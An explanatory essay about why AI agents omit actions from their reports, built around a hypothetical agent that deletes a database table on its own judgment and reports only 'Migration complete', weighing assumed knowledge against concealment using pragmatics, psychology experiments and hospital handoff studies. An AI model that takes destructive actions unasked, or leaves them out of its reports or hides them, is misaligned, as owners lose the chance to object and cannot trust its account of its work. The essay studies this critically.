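# AI agents that leave actions unreported because they assume the user already knows

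## Why people and machines leave out what they think others know

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. It reads files, runs commands and sends messages, then reports to the person who set the task. The report has to leave out most of what the agent did, because nobody wants to read a list of two hundred commands. But agents also leave out things the person needed to know. One possible innocent reason is that the agent wrongly assumes the person already knows them. People make the same mistake with each other, and philosophers and psychologists had learned a good deal about it before AI agents existed.

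Suppose the owner of a small mail-order firm asks an agent to move the firm's customer database to a new server. Partway through, the agent finds a table called "customers 2019", compares a few rows with the main table, decides it is a duplicate and deletes it. The command and the server's confirmation appear in the output returned to the agent. The agent copies everything else, checks that the new server responds, and writes "Migration complete." The owner reads only that message, which doesn't mention the deletion.

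The owner is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The deletion was a *tool call*, a single action by the agent, like reading a file or running a command. The software around the model, not the model, records the tool calls and their results in a *log*. "Migration complete" is the *final report*. The deletion is in the log but not in the final report, so leaving it out is an *omission*, whatever the reason. Coding agents omit most actions in this broad sense. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that coding agents' reports refer to about one action in eleven.

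### Access, display and knowledge

If the agent did assume that the owner knew about the deleted table, it may have confused access or display with knowledge. The owner had access to a record of the deletion, because the log sits in a folder the owner can open. The agent may also have displayed the deletion on the owner's screen as it worked. But to know about it, the owner had to read the line and understand that a table was gone.

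Even a reader who goes through everything a coding agent displays can lack information about its work. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, acting as the reader, questions about 37 coding tasks. It scored 73.6% when given all the text the terminal had displayed, some 25,000 characters on average, and 92.7% when given the agent's full working context. The model went through every line, but Xu and colleagues point out that the terminal text measures what a person had access to, which may be far more than the person read or remembers.

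An agent can easily confuse what it has seen with what its owner has seen. A language model receives the owner's instruction and the server's output as parts of one long text. The owner may not have seen that output, because some products print every command while others collapse the commands or display only the final message. The model often can't tell from its text which kind of product it is running in.

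An agent may also have more than one principal. If the mail-order firm rents the agent from a software company, engineers at that company may be able to read the log while the owner gets only the final report. An agent that treats the two as a single reader might leave the deletion out of the report because the engineers can see it. In *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) discuss a general form of this problem called "context collapse", in which several distinct audiences merge into one and the speaker can no longer fit the message to each.

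### Why silence is usually good communication

Competent speakers normally leave out what the other person already knows. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) observed that talk is mostly cooperative and set out maxims that people expect each other to follow. Two of these are to give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and to give no more. In his analogy, someone fixing a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice had doubts about the second maxim, since surplus information might merely waste time. But he also saw that it could do harm by raising side issues or making hearers look for a point that isn't there. An owner who gets a report listing every temporary file may well miss the line about the customer table.

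How much a report needs to contain depends on what the reader already knows, which makes the concept of *common ground* useful here. In the simplest case, *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) equates it with common belief. A proposition is common belief in a group if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Stalnaker wrote in 1978 that to assert something already in the common ground is "to attempt to do something that is already done" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*).

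Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know, but neither knows that the other does. One joint email would have made it common ground. Similarly, when an owner later finds the deletion in the log, both owner and agent know about it, but the agent doesn't know that the owner does, and the owner has to guess why the agent didn't report it.

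Speakers rely on their own estimate of the common ground, and that estimate can be wrong. An agent that doesn't report deleting a table because it assumes the owner knows is relying on its belief that the deletion is common belief. But on Stalnaker's definitions, something is common belief only if every party believes that it is. The owner has never heard of the deletion and so doesn't believe this, which means the deletion is not common belief, however confident the agent may be.

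Facts can also enter the common ground without anyone saying them. Stalnaker imagines two Californians sitting together in the evening when the lights go out. Each can tell that the other has noticed, so neither needs to mention it. He calls this a manifest event. The owner doesn't see an agent's deletion happen, but in the agent's context it looks a lot like a manifest event because it appears in plain text in the middle of their conversation. The psychologist Herbert Clark, in his 2025 entry on common ground for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces the common ground between particular people to events they experience jointly, typically while attending to the same thing. An agent that works alone for an hour shares no such events with its owner.

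Speakers need some way of finding out whether they have been understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process *grounding*. A speaker presents something, and the contribution is complete only once the hearer has given evidence of understanding it. Until then, the hearer may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may not have caught the words, or may have missed their meaning. The speaker can't tell which from an absence of complaints. So people look for positive evidence, such as a "yeah", a sensible next remark or continued attention, until they have enough for the purpose at hand. Some purposes require more evidence than others. In a set of calls to British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan describe, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time.

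By this standard a line of tool output is very poorly grounded, because nobody replied to it and the agent couldn't tell whether anyone was looking. The owner could go back to it later, but that doesn't help much. Clark and Brennan make the same point about email, which stays available for review but may not be read promptly. Deleting a table surely calls for stronger evidence that the owner knows about it than opening a file does. Clark and Brennan also argue that people in conversation try to keep down the total work for both sides. The agent's silence adds to that total, since one sentence in the final report would save the owner a search through the log.

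### How an omission misleads without a lie

When the agent reports only "Migration complete," the owner concludes that there is nothing else they need to know, because a cooperative agent would have mentioned it. That conclusion is reasonable if the agent is following the maxims of quantity. But the owner now has a false belief about the firm's data, even though every word of the report is true.

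Grice distinguishes several ways of failing to fulfil a maxim. A speaker can opt out openly, by saying that their lips are sealed, and then the hearer knows that something is missing. A speaker who violates a maxim quietly is in some cases "liable to mislead", whether or not they intend to. An agent that misjudges the common ground may be following the maxims as well as it can, by reporting exactly what it thinks the owner doesn't know. The owner then interprets its silence as though both of them had started from the same facts.

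How much damage an omission does depends on timing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent may act on a claim such as "this table is a duplicate" if it has seen that the claim holds, if the user has settled the question when asked, or if it discloses the doubt while the user can still reverse the act. Suppose an agent deletes the table during a migration, and the old server keeps backups for a week. A report that mentions the deletion gives the owner a week to object, but if the report says only "Migration complete", the backups expire without the owner knowing there was time to object.

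### Four explanations of an omission

At least four things could explain why the agent didn't report deleting the table. It may have wrongly believed that the owner knew about the deletion, perhaps because it appeared in the output. This is omission from assumed knowledge. The agent may instead have written its report without estimating what the owner knew, as a person absorbed in a job might mention "the second one" to someone who has just walked in. It may have judged that the deletion didn't matter because the table was a duplicate. Or it may have left the deletion out so that the owner would not discover it, which is concealment.

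An agent can be said to believe, wrongly, that its owner knows something if its reports depend on an estimate of what the owner knows and that estimate is wrong. This doesn't require any view about machine minds. If the agent makes no such estimate, there is no mistake about the owner's knowledge for better information to correct.

The final report reads the same in all four cases. A test by Zhao and colleagues shows how little the bare fact of an omission gives away. They gave 13 models requests such as cancelling a reservation, with a search result that displayed one matching record and a count of two, and with a tool for undoing the act. Of the 12 models that went ahead, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The count was there in the tool output. Perhaps the models took the user to have seen it, or perhaps they made nothing of it, and the figures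 fit either story. (These were older models. On the irreversible version of such tasks, the newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and then held back.)

In theory, two interventions should distinguish between the explanations. The principal can ask the agent directly, "Did you delete anything?" Or someone can tell the agent, before it writes its report, that the principal has seen none of the tool output.

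| Explanation | If the principal asks directly | If the agent learns that the principal saw nothing |
|---|---|---|
| False belief that the principal knows | Full answer, perhaps pointing back to the output | The deletion now appears in the report |
| No thought about what the principal knows | Full answer | Hard to predict: the notice may prompt the agent to consider its reader, or may have no effect |
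| Judgment that the fact does not matter | Full answer, perhaps calling the deletion minor | No change, since the owner's ignorance does not make a trivial fact important |
| Concealment | Evasion, denial or half an answer | No change, or more silence, since discovery has become less likely |

Asking the agent directly whether it deleted anything is mainly a test for concealment. An honest answer is evidence against concealment but doesn't rule it out, because an agent that prefers to keep quiet may still be unwilling to lie, or may assume that anyone who asks about deletions has already looked at the log. The owner also has little reason to ask without knowing that the agent deleted anything.

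Questioning an agent can help show whether it has lost a fact by the time it reports. Xu and colleagues questioned copies of their coding agents at several points in the work. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, while a reader who had only the reports answered 52.0% correctly, so the agents still had most of the information they had left out. This is consistent with agents assuming too much about what the reader knew, but also with agents not considering the reader or thinking the details unimportant. The result is weak evidence for or against concealment, because the tasks gave the agents no obvious reason to hide anything.

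If an agent leaves an action out of its report because it wrongly believes the user already knows about it, correcting that belief should put the action back in. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers took 256 points at which an agent had to report back and had it rewrite its reply under different instructions, keeping its earlier work the same. One condition added a notice to the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) explaining that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier replies. The share of unusable replies went from 0.52 to 0.50, a difference within the noise. Another condition repeated the notice when the agent was about to write and listed what the reply must contain, including what the agent had done and a definition of every name the user had not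 seen. This reduced the share of unusable replies to 0.43, and the average number of key results missing from each reply fell from 0.68 to 0.54.

This result is weak evidence that agents write without consulting any estimate of the reader, rather than omitting things because they hold false beliefs about the user. Replies in this study failed mostly because they used labels and references the user had never seen, a different fault from leaving out a deletion. The notice on its own appeared in the system prompt, while the list of requirements appeared just as the agent began to write, so placement may explain some of the difference. The 95% interval for the notice also runs from a slight worsening to a reduction of 0.112, which is larger than the 0.098 reduction from the full list.

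## Experiments on speakers who overestimate what listeners know

Nobody has established whether AI agents estimate what their users know. People do make such estimates, and psychologists can check them by asking speakers how much a listener understood and then asking the listener. In most of these experiments, speakers overestimated how much listeners understood. Psychologists disagree about how large the error is and how easily people avoid it.

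### Tapped songs and ambiguous sentences

Elizabeth Newton ran the best-known of these experiments for a 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford. Some participants, the tappers, each chose a song from a list of 25 familiar ones, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tapped its rhythm on a table. Others listened and tried to name it. Listeners identified three of 120 tapped songs (2.5%), according to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*. The tappers had predicted 50%, according to another retelling with the same title. Tappers hear the melody in their heads as they tap, but listeners hear only the taps.

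The gap is probably so wide because few people have tried to recognise a song from knocking, which left the tappers with little experience on which to base a forecast. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), the University of Chicago psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly used a task closer to ordinary conversation. Speakers in 40 pairs read aloud sentences they knew were ambiguous and tried to convey one particular meaning. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man may have the gun.

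Schonwlad reports in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, the university's own article on the study, that listeners misunderstood 39% of the time. Schonwlad also writes that listeners had misunderstood in 46% of the cases where speakers thought they had succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with the 39%, because speakers would then have failed more often when they thought they had succeeded than they did overall. The figures are consistent if speakers failed to notice 46% of the misunderstandings. Out of 100 sentences, listeners would have misunderstood 39, and speakers would have counted 18 of those as successes. Speakers also wrongly thought they had failed in 12% of cases, which would be about 7 of the 61 sentences that listeners did understand. On this reading, speakers thought listeners had understood 72 sentences, when they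 had understood 61.

A second experiment suggests that knowing the intended meaning isn't enough to produce the error. Keysar and Henly played recordings of the pairs to observers, told them what each speaker had meant, and asked which meaning the listener had understood. These observers had the same information as the speakers but did not systematically overestimate the listeners' understanding. The act of speaking seems to contribute to the error. In Schonwlad's article, Keysar says that the mental effort of speaking makes it hard to notice how difficult the message is for someone else.

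Grounding relies on listeners giving evidence that they have understood. Even a sincere "yes" from these listeners, if asked, would have been poor evidence, because they were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood.

### Three mechanisms

The economists Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber coined the phrase *curse of knowledge* in 1989 for the trouble well-informed people have predicting the judgments of less-informed ones. Someone who knows that a database table is gone has to set that fact aside to imagine a reader who doesn't know it. An encyclopedia entry, *Curse of knowledge*, gives two possible reasons for this difficulty. People may be unable to suppress what they know, which makes them overestimate what others know. Or they may mistake their own familiarity with a topic for a sign that everyone knows about it. In support of the second explanation, the entry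 cites an experiment in which students who had seen some questions on an earlier day, but not the answers, expected more people to know the answers than other students did. Warning people about the bias didn't reduce it, and neither did paying them to be accurate.

The *illusion of transparency* is an error about how clear the message is, not about what the listener already knows. Speakers who mean that Angela had the gun hear that meaning in their own intonation and assume that listeners hear it too. Keysar and Henly concluded that speakers underestimate how ambiguous their words are and overestimate how much their cues help. Under the curse of knowledge, the agent that deleted the customer table would leave the deletion out of its final report because it assumed the user already knew. If it had the illusion of transparency instead, it would write "cleaned up duplicates" and believe it had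 reported the deletion.

A third idea, *anchoring and adjustment*, describes how either error could arise. Speakers start from their own view and adjust it using what they know about the listener, but adjusting takes effort and they stop too early. If this is right, the errors should lean toward the speaker's own view and get worse when speakers are in a hurry.

Horton and Keysar tested this in *When do speakers take into account common ground?* (1996). In an example from a University of Edinburgh course page on common ground, a speaker has to describe a triangle while a smaller one is also in view. Sometimes the addressee can see the smaller triangle too, and sometimes only the speaker can. "The large triangle" helps only if the addressee can also see the smaller one. Speakers with enough time took account of what the addressee could see, but under time pressure they used a hidden object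 for comparison about as readily as a shared one. Horton and Keysar concluded that people plan their first wording without adapting it to the listener, then check it for conflicts with the common ground.

The speaker sees the same two triangles in both conditions, which rules out a common flaw in such studies. If a speaker uses a word that the listener also knows, that may only be because the speaker knows it. Keysar argued in *Unconfounding Common Ground* that a fair test has to keep the speaker's information constant and vary only whether the listener shares it.

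Eye movements provide more direct evidence that people start from their own perspective and then correct for it. In *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010), 48 students (the directors) told others (the addressees) which objects to move in a grid of sixteen slots. The directors could not see into five of the slots, and the addressees knew this. If the grid held a computer mouse in an open slot and a toy mouse in a blocked one, a director who said "the mouse" could only mean the computer mouse. Each director worked once with a friend and once with a stranger.

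The addressees glanced at the toy mouse, or a similar decoy, about equally often with a friend (63%) and with a stranger (65%). But those working with a friend took longer to shift their gaze to the right object, and they grabbed the decoy in 24% of trials, against 15% with a stranger. Addressees in both groups had the same first impulse but corrected it less effectively with a friend. They were following instructions, however, and speakers may correct themselves somewhat differently.

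### Why more shared knowledge can cause more mistakes

If people correct their first guess less when they feel close to someone, they should also correct it less when they share a lot of knowledge with that person. Wu and Keysar tested this in 2007 with 40 pairs of undergraduates and 24 odd shapes, each with a made-up name. One member of each pair, the director, learned all 24 names. Half of the partners learned 18 of the names and the other half learned only 6, and the directors knew which group their partner was in. The director then had the partner try to pick out one shape from three on a screen, using either its name or a description.

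Directors who shared 18 names with their partners used more names overall, including more of the names that only the directors knew. Live Science's *Study: Familiarity Can Muddle Communication* reports that partners in these pairs were twice as likely to ask for clarification. Wu and Keysar suggest that speakers rely on a rough sense of how much they and the partner have in common instead of checking each name separately, which leads to mistakes with names the partner hasn't learned. Keysar told Live Science that "when they have something really new to share," people often present it as though the other person already knew it.

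Closeness has a similar effect on speakers' predictions. Savitsky and colleagues had speakers read ambiguous phrases aloud to a friend and two strangers, trying to convey one of four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express irritation, interest, suspicion or a playful hint at a surprise party. Speakers then guessed how many of ten phrases each listener had understood. In a first study with 60 students, speakers expected their friend to do much better than the strangers. Friends did only slightly better, and the difference could have been chance.

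In a second study the researchers recruited 24 couples who had been married for 14.4 years on average. In a laboratory test of ten phrases, listeners understood their spouses no better than they understood strangers. Yet speakers were more confident that a spouse had understood (6.27 on a ten-point scale, against 5.00 for a stranger). Listeners were also more confident with a spouse, and neither side's confidence was related to accuracy. Savitsky and colleagues add that closeness can help in other ways. A friend may feel freer to ask what you meant, and a chef and sous-chef may communicate very well about cooking.

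Listeners similarly overestimate their own understanding when a language partly overlaps with theirs. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their comprehension more for Spanish than for Northern Jiangsu Chinese, and Mandarin speakers showed the opposite pattern. Partial overlap made people more confident, and that confidence accounted for the overestimate. A client who half understands a technical report may also overestimate their understanding and see no reason to ask a question.

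### Speakers who keep track

Other researchers think this picture underestimates speakers. Heller, Gorman and Tanenhaus repeated Wu and Keysar's experiment but looked at whole utterances instead of counting names. *What's in a Name?* (Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus, 2016) reports that when directors in that study used a name their partner had never learned, they almost always added a description, something like "the Inta, the yellow thing that looks like a worm". They mostly reserved bare names for shapes that both people knew. A director who adds a description isn't assuming that the partner knows the name.

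In a follow-up experiment, participants were told that each item would come up only once, so directors had no reason to teach a name for later use, yet they added descriptions to unshared names even more often. This considerably weakens the evidence from Wu and Keysar's name counts, since some of the names they counted as mistakes probably came with all the help a partner needed. Some of the partners in their study really were confused, though, because the added descriptions don't explain the extra requests for clarification.

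How the two people came to share the knowledge matters a great deal. Gorman, Gegg-Harrison and colleagues (2011), in *Memory Representations Supporting Speakers’ Choice of Referring Expression*, taught 30 pairs the names of monsters and robots. The director and partner learned about half of the names together, and the director learned the rest alone. Directors rarely used a bare name for a creature that only they had studied. When asked afterwards which names they had learned together and which alone, they were right 97% of the time.

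In a second experiment, the partners learned the shared names separately, and the experimenters told the director which ones the partner knew. Directors now used more bare names that the partner had never learned. They also asked more questions like "Do you know Inta?", so they seem to have been aware that they were unsure. Directors who had studied alone could still sort the names correctly 91% of the time, compared with 98% for comparable directors who had studied alongside their partner. So most of them knew which names their partner had learned but sometimes failed to use that knowledge when they spoke.

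Gorman and colleagues explain this through ordinary memory. A person who learned a name while sitting next to a partner tends to remember the partner along with the name, and so doesn't need to keep track separately of who knows it. When directors learn every name alone, their memories of shared and unshared names are much the same. A third group of directors learned the shared names with someone other than their eventual partner, but who knew exactly what that partner knew. They did better than directors who had studied alone, but were less sure of themselves than those who had studied with the partner.

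Speakers can also adapt to a listener without any such history. In *Adjustment of speaker’s referential expressions to an addressee’s likely knowledge*, participants described film characters to someone who had to identify them and put them in order. Speakers gave more information about characters the listener probably didn't know, even though nobody had established which ones the listener knew. The increase was larger for speakers who did better on a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or want.

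Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus question whether starting from one's own knowledge is a bias at all. Students in a psychology experiment mostly talk to other students. Without other information, assuming that the listener probably knows what they know is better than guessing at random, and a sensible speaker will revise that assumption as evidence comes in. This seems right for two students, but the argument is weaker when the speaker has just spent an hour reading material that the listener has never opened.

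The evidence that people misjudge others' beliefs is also weaker than it once looked. In a much-cited 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom, a girl named Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave red a 34% chance on average, compared with 23% among those who knew only that Denise had moved it. Vicki doesn't know that her violin was moved, so the participants' own knowledge seems to have influenced their estimates of where she would look.

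*Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) reports seven repetitions of Birch and Bloom's experiment, with 3,074 participants in total. The effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers, was 0.469 in Birch and Bloom's data and 0.20 in the seven new experiments combined. A study would need 394 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.20, and Birch and Bloom had about 50. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt doubt that the effect matters much in everyday life. They also question what the task measures, because in two of their experiments, participants who knew that the violin was in the purple container gave the red container a higher rating than participants who didn't know where the violin was. Simple self-centredness doesn't explain that result.

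The effect does seem to exist. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, found it reliably across three experiments with 283, 281 and 744 participants. But the violin task asks people directly what someone else believes and gives them as long as they like to answer. Someone writing a report at the end of a long job gets no such prompt, and may never consider what the reader knows even if they would do well on the violin task.

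### When people take something to be common knowledge

An owner may learn the same facts by watching an agent's commands scroll past or by reading them later in a log, but only in the first case might the agent reasonably think that both of them were watching. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, studied how people tell such situations apart. Common knowledge, like Stalnaker's common belief, involves an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, which nobody can hold in mind. The researchers proposed that people use a shortcut, treating an event as common knowledge if it happens in the open, where everyone can see everyone else seeing it.

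In their first study, 60 participants read stories about two neighbours, Edward and Sally. In one version, a car crashes in front of both of them. In another, only Edward sees the crash, and Sally's roommate phones to tell her that it happened and that Edward saw it. Edward cannot know about the call. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward was having various thoughts, such as "A car crash just happened", "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", and longer chains of this kind.

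When the two neighbours had seen the crash together, participants rated their certainty that Edward thought Sally knew he was aware of it at 76.2 out of 100 on average. The rating fell only to 72.5 for the longest chain. It was far lower when Sally had heard about the crash by phone, but still above zero, although it should have been zero. A second study with 57 participants used cartoons of two security guards who each see a student spill coffee in a library. In one cartoon, bookshelves stand between the guards, so neither knows that the other saw anything. Participants still gave ratings between 30.2 and 35.5 to the thoughts in which one guard thinks the other knows what he saw.

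De Freitas and colleagues call this a vicarious curse of knowledge, because the participants made the mistake on behalf of a character. Some of the effect may come from people's reluctance to use the bottom of a rating scale. The researchers doubt that this explains all of it, and their own experience supports that doubt. While designing the study, two of them assumed that one character knew more about the other's knowledge than the story justified, until the third caught the mistake.

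The participants did get the main distinction right. In the second study, 89.5% accepted an extremely long chain of "she knows that he knows" when the guards had seen each other, and only 17.5% did when the bookshelves blocked their view. Arrows in the cartoons showed participants exactly who was looking at what, whereas an agent usually has no such cue when deciding whether its owner saw a command run on a screen.

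### After a long joint task

Suppose the owner of the mail-order firm and the agent spend a morning agreeing which tables to move, and the agent deletes the "customers 2019" table while working alone in the afternoon. If agents behave like Wu and Keysar's directors, the long morning of joint planning makes the agent more likely to write its report as if the owner already knew what it found in the afternoon. Most of its mistakes would involve what it learned alone, and it might still report the jointly planned work very well.

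Whether this happens probably depends on how well the agent separates the morning's conversation with its owner from the afternoon's tool output. Gorman and colleagues' directors told shared names from unshared ones by remembering which they had learned with their partner. An agent has the conversation and the tool output in one long text, so it might resemble a director who learned every name alone and can hardly tell them apart. But it might also do better than a person, because that text normally marks which messages came from the owner and which from a tool. The human experiments can't settle this, because people lose track when they are tired, hurried or fond of each other, and it is far from obvious that any of those causes applies to a language model.

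Researchers could easily test the prediction by following Keysar's rule for fair experiments. They could have an agent make the same deletion, with the same output, after either a short or a long conversation with the owner, and count how often its report mentions the deletion. They would also need to ask the agent directly about the deletion, since after a long conversation it might omit the deletion because it forgot, rather than because it assumed the owner knew. Giving the agent more time to revise its report would help to test anchoring. If the agent starts from its own view and corrects it too little, it should add some of the missing facts when given more time.

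These experiments with people are more relevant to unexplained labels, the main fault Jiang and colleagues found in agents, than to omitted events. Wu and Keysar's directors told their partners which shape to pick, but used a name the partners had never learned. Leaving out a whole event is a larger omission, and none of these experiments measured how often people do it.

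## Doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift

Hospital doctors work in shifts, so a doctor going home has to tell a colleague about patients the colleague may never have met. This conversation, called a hand-off or handover, resembles an AI agent's final report because one side has spent hours with the facts and the other has a few minutes to take them in. Researchers have also counted how often doctors leave out whole events, which the laboratory experiments on speakers did not measure.

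In *Morning Handover of On-Call Issues*, Devlin, Kozij and colleagues (2014) studied trainee doctors and medical students on call overnight at two teaching hospitals. Over 26 days, the researchers identified 141 clinically important issues that had come up during the night. The trainees left 57 of them (40.4%) out of the morning handover, as Becker's Hospital Review reports, and wrote nothing in the patient's medical record about 121 (85.8%). At least 37 issues must therefore have been missing from both.

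These figures don't show why the trainees said nothing. They may have forgotten, run out of time, thought that a problem they had dealt with no longer mattered, or assumed that the day team had already heard. To find out, someone would have to ask them what they thought the day team knew.

### What interns believed they had passed on

For *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) interviewed interns (doctors in their first year after medical school) at a children's hospital in Chicago and asked them a similar question. Interns finishing an overnight shift spent 10 to 15 minutes going through their patients with the intern relieving them. UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010) adds that they did this in a room set aside for hand-offs, with more experienced doctors supervising.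 Hand-offs at many hospitals are much less organised.

After the hand-off, the outgoing intern predicted what the incoming intern would list as the most important information they had received about each patient, and the reasons behind it. The incoming intern then made the list. Both could consult the written hand-off notes. The researchers conducted 52 interviews, 59% of those possible, covering 72 patients.

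In 60% of cases, the outgoing intern failed to communicate the most important piece of information about a patient, despite believing they had. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items, such as why a patient was taking a particular drug. Yet both groups of interns rated their hand-offs highly. With only 72 patients, the first figure has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way, so the true rate at this hospital could have been anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

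The 60% comes from comparing outgoing interns' predictions with their colleagues' lists, so it doesn't mean that interns left out 60% of the key facts. An outgoing intern may have left a fact out, mentioned it too vaguely, or stated it clearly to a colleague who thought something else mattered more. Doctors do disagree about what matters. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, experts judged more than 60% of the information that physicians passed on to be unnecessary, and almost half of the essential information to be missing. But Chang and colleagues asked outgoing interns to predict their colleague's list, not to make their own, so a mismatch means the intern was wrong about what the colleague had taken from the conversation, even if the intern had mentioned every fact.

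Boaz Keysar, who worked on the study and on many of the laboratory experiments, told UChicago Medicine that one might expect less miscommunication when the stakes are high, but that "the opposite is true". The study had no low-stakes hand-offs for comparison, so it can't support that claim, but it does show that high stakes and supervision were not enough to prevent the error.

### Which explanations the study can separate

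The study is useful for understanding innocent omissions because the outgoing interns wanted their colleagues to know these facts. An intern who left out a fact probably still thought it was important, since they expected their colleague to name it among the most important. They were also very unlikely to be hiding it, because someone hiding a fact would hardly expect the other person to report it.

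The remaining possibilities are that the interns had a false belief about what their colleague knew or that they didn't think about it at all, and the study can't distinguish the two. The interns clearly had false beliefs when the researchers interviewed them. But the interview question required them to think about what their colleague knew, and they may not have done so during the hand-off.

The interns were also wrong about what they had just told a colleague, not about what the colleague knew beforehand. That fits the illusion of transparency better than it fits leaving something out because they assumed the colleague knew it.

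Some nurses describe assuming that colleagues already know. In *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units*, staff who had cared for the same patients for a long time thought it unnecessary to pass on everything, especially details that identified the patients. "We already know the patients," one said. This assumption may often be correct and efficient, and consistent with Grice's maxims. Others interviewed said they forgot things during hectic shifts or had no time to talk before the next patients arrived. One described a technician who had not been told that a patient was to go without heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, but didn't explain why the technician hadn't been told.

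Vineet Arora, one of the doctors behind the Chicago study, gives both causes in Today's Hospitalist's *Problems with handoffs*: "We use vague language and assume people know what we're talking about." Arora is an experienced doctor and is probably right, but nobody in these studies corrected a doctor's assumption and checked whether the doctor then mentioned the missing fact.

The Chicago interns successfully passed on 65% of tasks to be done and 69% of advice about what might happen next, but only 38% of plain facts. Perhaps people remember what they will have to act on. "I deleted customers 2019" is a plain fact, whereas "I deleted customers 2019, so check before Friday, when the backup expires" also gives the owner something to do. If owners are like interns, they are more likely to take in the second message, though nobody has tested this with agents' reports.

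### A hand-off with fixed steps

Doctors at several North American children's hospitals developed a structured hand-off called I-PASS, named after the initials of its five steps. *Tool: I-PASS*, a guide from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes each step. The patient in the examples here is invented.

| Step | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable, unstable, or a "watcher" | "She's a watcher." |
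| Patient summary | Events so far and the treatment plan | "Four years old, came in yesterday with asthma, on an inhaler every two hours." |
| Action list | Tasks, with times and who does them | "Please listen to her chest at midnight." |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might happen, and what to do then | "If she needs the inhaler more often, call the senior doctor." |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor sums up, asks questions and restates the key tasks | "So I check her at midnight, and call if two hours is too long?" |

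Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested the I-PASS hand-off program in nine hospitals (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing it, then measured again for six months at the same time of year. Research nurses searched medical records and incident reports and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then decided whether each incident was an error and whether it had harmed the patient.

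Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. All nine elements the researchers had chosen to look for in the written notes became more common, as did all five in the conversations, including the receiver's restatement. The conversations took hardly any longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

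### How far the evidence goes

The study had no comparison hospitals that carried on as before, so something else may have made patients safer over the same period. The nurses collecting the data also knew whether a hospital had started using I-PASS, although the doctors classifying the incidents did not. Harm that doctors could not have prevented barely changed (3.0 and 2.8 events per 100 admissions), which counts against both worries. It probably would have fallen too if the nurses had become less thorough.

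Other results are harder to interpret. Medication errors made up about half of all errors before the change, and they fell only from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, which could be chance. Errors in taking a patient's history or doing a physical exam fell from 43 to none, a drop so complete that it may reflect a change in how people recorded these errors. Hand-offs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors did not fall significantly at three of them.

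The hospitals also introduced much more than the five steps. Doctors attended a two-hour workshop and practised in role play, senior staff watched them and gave feedback, and posters promoted the programme. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which parts mattered most. It might have been the fixed fields, the restatement, or just the presence of a senior doctor who cared about hand-offs.

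The same group later tried I-PASS in 32 hospitals, including wards for adults. In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) report that the share of spoken hand-offs that usually or always included all five elements rose from 20% to 66%. Observers rated 31% of receivers' restatements very good or excellent beforehand and 83% afterwards. Harm that doctors blamed on poor hand-offs fell by 47%.

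This last figure is weak evidence because it comes from surveys that asked doctors how many of their patients had been harmed by a bad hand-off. About 59% of the doctors replied. The Chicago interns rated their hand-offs highly even when the most important fact had not got through, so doctors may be poor at noticing which hand-offs went wrong. Doctors who have just finished a training programme may also be slower to blame the hand-off. Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no part in the company analysed the data.

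Independent researchers have had less success. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an AHRQ review by Shekelle, Motala and Lawson (2025), concludes with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. But the evidence for better patient outcomes comes almost entirely from I-PASS's developers, and neither of the two randomised trials found a statistically significant effect. The reviewers point out that many of the outcomes in these trials, such as length of stay, would be slow to change even if hand-offs improved.

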